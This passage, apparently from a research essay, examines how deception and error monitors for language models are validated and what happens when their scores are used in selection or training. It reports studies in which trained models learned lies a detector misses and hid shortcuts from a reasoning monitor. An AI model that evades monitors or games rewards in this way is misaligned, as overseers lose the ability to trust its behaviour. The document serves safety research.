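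Counting successes doesn't help much either. If the surrogate-trained probe wins on four shifts out of four, it could still lose on up to 53% of such shifts (at 95% confidence, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). With eight wins out of eight, the limit is 31%, and bringing it below 5% would take 59 wins in a row. These calculations assume that the developer picked the shifts at random from the class, but researchers usually test on whichever datasets are available.

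A few datasets can still be enough to reject a target. If the probe's scores are inverted under one realistic shift, the probe is unsafe to use wherever that shift may occur, however good its other results are.

### Accepting, restricting or rejecting the target

A surrogate target is worth accepting if its probe beats the text-only detector and both direct probes on most shifts, and its likely worst result on a new shift is tolerable. The comparison should use both AUROC and the detection rate at an acceptable false-alarm rate. The probe must also pass the tests in which confounders oppose the outcome. If it fails only in a recognisable class of shifts, the developer can restrict it to the others, provided the operator will know when an excluded shift has happened. If the direct probe trained on varied data does equally well, the developer should reject the surrogate, because it adds a source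 of failure for no benefit.

Testing has to continue after deployment, because a team that follows Schultzberg's rule no longer collects outcomes for the changes it ships without a live test. In one simulation, large improvements in the score stopped helping users partway through. From then on, 31% of the shipped changes had no benefit or did harm, compared with a promised maximum of 10%. Checking ordinary live tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs, because those tests covered the changes with moderate scores. When the team also ran live tests on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have shipped untested, it detected the problem in 96% of runs.

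If people review only the answers a monitor flags, they will never see the deceptive answers it misses, so they also need to review a random sample of unflagged answers. This can take a lot of work when deceptive answers are rare, because the sample has to be large. Suppose that 1% of answers are deceptive and that the monitor flags 60% of those and 5% of the rest. A random sample of 5,000 unflagged answers would contain about 21 deceptive ones. If a distribution shift halved the detection rate to 30%, it would contain about 37. With a sample of 1,000, the counts would be about four and seven, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

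The developer should also audit some of the shifts that seemed safe. If the surrogate barely changes after an update, that is a reason to label fewer answers, but if the developer labels none, they cannot discover that the surrogate has stopped tracking errors.

### Whether validation can replace understanding

This procedure judges a probe by its results, so no one has to work out how the model represents truth or deception. One objection is that the effort this saves in building the probe is needed later to validate it.

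For deception, each part of the validation seems to need the missing knowledge. Whether researchers label lies, prompt for them or build model organisms, they have to establish why a model gave a false answer. They also need scores from many harmless models to set a threshold, and those models may differ from the suspect one in training method, answer length or style. Even on this objection, extensive behavioural tests may turn out to be good enough. The objection is also much weaker where people can judge the outcome from the text, as with factual errors or jailbreak attempts.

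Mechanistic understanding isn't yet good enough to replace behavioural tests of a surrogate target. Current explanations of what happens inside a model leave a lot out, and researchers would have to check them against the model's behaviour anyway. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that neither internal nor behavioural methods are highly reliable, and recommends internal tools as one part of a portfolio. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more critical of measuring progress in interpretability by performance on stand-in tasks. Those tasks are also surrogates, so good results on them need the same scrutiny.

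Gupta and colleagues also discuss the objection that waiting for strong evidence could be dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic. They agree that weak evidence can justify precautions such as monitoring and further investigation, but they don't think it justifies presenting an uncertain result as settled.

Evidence from medicine supports the reply more than the objection. Cardiologists had a reasonable theory about extra heartbeats, and only a trial that counted deaths refuted it. Understanding the mechanism is most useful for deciding what to test. For example, a developer who knows that entropy can't reveal an error the model repeats consistently can include fine-tuning among the shifts to test.

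## What changes when the monitor's score is used to select or train models

A developer with a working monitor will be tempted to use its scores to improve the model, by picking the candidate with the fewest flagged answers or by training a model to avoid flags. The earlier validation doesn't cover this, because it used shifts such as new topics, personas and ordinary fine-tuning, which nobody had chosen for their effect on the monitor. Training on the score is more like giving patients a new drug designed to improve the surrogate endpoint. Such training favours whatever change lowers the score most easily, whether or not the model becomes more truthful.

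In the earlier bridge example, the model answered 1932 six times out of ten. Suppose the right answer is 1923, which it gave three times. Training that rewards low semantic entropy could teach the model to answer 1932 every time. Entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0 and the share of right answers from 30% to 0, which is a surrogate paradox. A direct target doesn't remove the problem. Its labels may record real errors or lies, but the probe's score only estimates them, so the score becomes a surrogate as soon as a model is trained on it.

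### Selecting among finished models

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) uses an example to distinguish selection from training. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, one with the goals its developers intended, but only 10% of the ideas work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 finished models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass, as do 90 of the 900 misaligned models. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. The developer would have to train between five and six models, on average, to get one that passes.

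This calculation assumes that 10% of misaligned models pass the test. It no longer applies if the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, because training can change that figure. MacDermott supposes that every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned one that passes. In that case, training needs only a small adjustment to produce a pass, and the chance that the resulting model is aligned probably stays near 10%. MacDermott acknowledges that this conclusion isn't a mathematical result, because nobody can be sure which path training will take.

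He compares the two cases to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and gives the money to the first person who can. That person probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first passer-by looks up the translation.

Selection has limits too. If 1% of candidates are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only about 2%. A commenter on the post points out that the ideas a developer tries may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. A pass on the first attempt would then mean a 50% chance of alignment, but a pass after two failures would mean about 1%. A developer who reports that a model passed should therefore also report how many earlier ones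 failed.

Real selection is also less random than in the example, because developers use the scores of earlier models to decide what to try next. MacDermott accepts that this is a step towards training on the test. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment, and that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards.

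### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the effect of using a lie detector in training. They used the paired replies in DolusChat and counted a reply as deceptive if it contradicted the facts in its prompt. They assumed that cheap reviewers prefer lies they don't notice, while expensive reviewers recognise lies and prefer the truth. A linear probe trained on 5% of the data determined which replies went to the expensive reviewers. The reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful reply and −1 for a detected lie.

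Suppose the detector caught a share t of lies at random. The average reward for lying would be

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is less than the reward for honesty whenever t is above one-third. The experiment needed a much better detector than that. With a training method called GRPO, more than 85% of the model's replies were deceptive once the detection rate fell below about 70% to 75%. In GRPO, the model writes several replies to each prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it can learn which lies go undetected. With DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of replies, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

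The table gives three runs with Llama 3.1 8B, each tested on 100 prompts. Before this training, the model lied in 22% of its replies.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Even with a detector AUROC of 0.993, whether training produced an honest model depended partly on the detection threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught about 91% of lies, and GRPO generally produced honest models. At 0.1%, it caught about 68%, and the outcome depended on the penalty for moving away from the mostly honest starting model. A strong penalty kept the trained model honest, but with a weak one, about 90% of its replies were undetected lies.

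Cundy and Gleave conclude that this kind of training is safest with a detection rate above 90% on the relevant kinds of lie, a method that doesn't let the model explore, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model, and a separate monitor held out of training. The detection rate may be the hardest condition to meet, since the detectors that Al Zami and colleagues tested missed more than half of the lies about hazardous questions. The 90% figure is also uncertain because it comes from one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters. When Cundy and Gleave used a better reward model (the model that predicts the reward for each reply during GRPO), they needed a more sensitive detector to produce honesty. More capable models might also require a more sensitive detector, although larger models tend to be easier to probe.

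In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Further training can make an agent better at avoiding the monitor, so a penalty that was once large enough to deter violations may no longer be. With Cundy and Gleave's rewards, if the detection rate fell from 50% to 20%, the average reward for a lie would rise from 0.5 to 1.4, which is more than the reward for honesty.

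### A penalty on written reasoning

Optimising a measure can make it misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

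Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more details of the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted mentions of shortcuts would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

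This result concerns written reasoning, so it can't show whether a probe that reads activations would fail in the same way. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that probes should be harder to evade than text monitors in ordinary reinforcement learning, because ordinary rewards depend on what a model writes and so put less pressure on its activations. It adds that suppressing an internal representation tends to damage the model's abilities. The argument is weaker when the probe's score is part of the reward, and the paper describes robustness to this pressure as unsettled.

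### Training directly on a probe's score

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) put probe scores directly into the training objective. In experiments on harmful requests, a model trained against a fixed probe satisfied it completely but still gave harmful help. Updating the probe after each training step worked much better, because the probe could adjust to changes in the model's activations.

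The researchers also used updated probes to make Qwen3 14B more honest. They trained the probes on lies told on instruction, then tested the model on the MASK benchmark, which measures lying under pressure. The share of honest responses rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with no loss of general ability. Here, optimising a surrogate improved honesty under pressure, which its labels didn't record. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the version of each model with the highest MASK score, and the test had only 100 prompts.

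New linear probes fitted after the training separated honest from dishonest replies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, almost the same as before. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, also restored high accuracy by fitting new probes after training. Both results are encouraging because the training didn't erase the information that a probe needs. But the AUROC for honesty was measured on the same kind of instructed lies that supplied the training data, and probes that score very well on instructed lies often fail on other kinds. Refitting also requires labelled examples, and nobody has reliable ones for strategic deception. A developer could therefore refit the probe on the surrogate and still not know whether it detects strategic deception.

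The monitor can instead read a frozen copy of the original model, so that training can't change the activations it sees for a given text. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. Their reward probes read the original model's activations and scored how well the trained model retracted or corrected doubtful claims. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model itself making fewer. Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it contributed 35 points, and the corrections themselves another 13. A developer who switched the monitor off after training would therefore lose most of the benefit. A frozen copy also doesn't prevent evasion. Cundy and Gleave's detector read the original model too, and the trained model still learned to write lies that the detector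 missed.

Whichever design a developer chooses, the monitor's score can't be the only evidence that training worked. The developer also needs labels for the outcome itself, including some from random audits of unflagged answers, and at least one monitor that wasn't used in training or selection.

### Fine-tuning a model so that its uncertainty reveals more

Training can also make a model's errors easier for a monitor to detect. Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats in every sample. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that Llama 3 8B gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD. They fine-tuned models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer, or trained them to prefer varied sets of answers to repetitive ones. They hoped a model would then reword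 its answer where it was right but give conflicting answers where it was wrong.

In one example, the model was asked what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50. The right answer is white. Before fine-tuning, the model answered orange all nine times. Afterwards, its answers included deep blue, black and gold, and silver and white. It was still wrong, but the disagreement among its answers now revealed the error.

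Combining the two methods raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.732 to 0.839 for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA. At a threshold that passed 80% of correct answers, entropy had missed 33.7% of errors on NQ Open and 30.3% on SQuAD. Fine-tuning on varied answers cut those shares to 19.0% and 22.4%. The improvement sometimes came with lower accuracy. The combined method lowered Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA from 58.8% to 52.8%, so the model became easier to monitor but made more errors. Training on preferences alone looks like the better option, since it left accuracy at 58.8% and still raised the AUROC to 0.807.

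The old validation doesn't carry over to the fine-tuned model, even though the monitor improved. Entropy also rose on correct answers, so the old threshold would flag more of them. The relationship between entropy and errors across shifts also changes. In the invented example with eight shifts, a 10-point rise in high-entropy answers predicted 8.6 points more errors. If this fine-tuning caused such a rise, that prediction could be badly wrong, because the model may be no less accurate than before. An entropy probe fitted to the original model has a further problem, because it learned to predict that model's entropy from activations that have since changed. Li, Dai and Li computed entropy from sampled answers and didn't test whether probes fitted before fine-tuning still worked.

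A developer could have the original model answer users and use the fine-tuned copy only to estimate uncertainty, so the model users see wouldn't change. In the researchers' tests, the copy's entropy predicted the original model's errors better than the original's entropy did in four of nine comparisons, including all three for Qwen. It did worse in the other five, so a developer would need to test this approach for each model.

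The threshold is the easiest part to repair. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that detect harmful prompts rather than false answers. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate changed by at least a factor of two. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target without new labels. For a monitor of factual errors, the equivalent is a stored set of questions that the fine-tuned model still answers correctly. To measure how many errors the monitor now catches, the developer also has to label some of the fine-tuned model's wrong answers.
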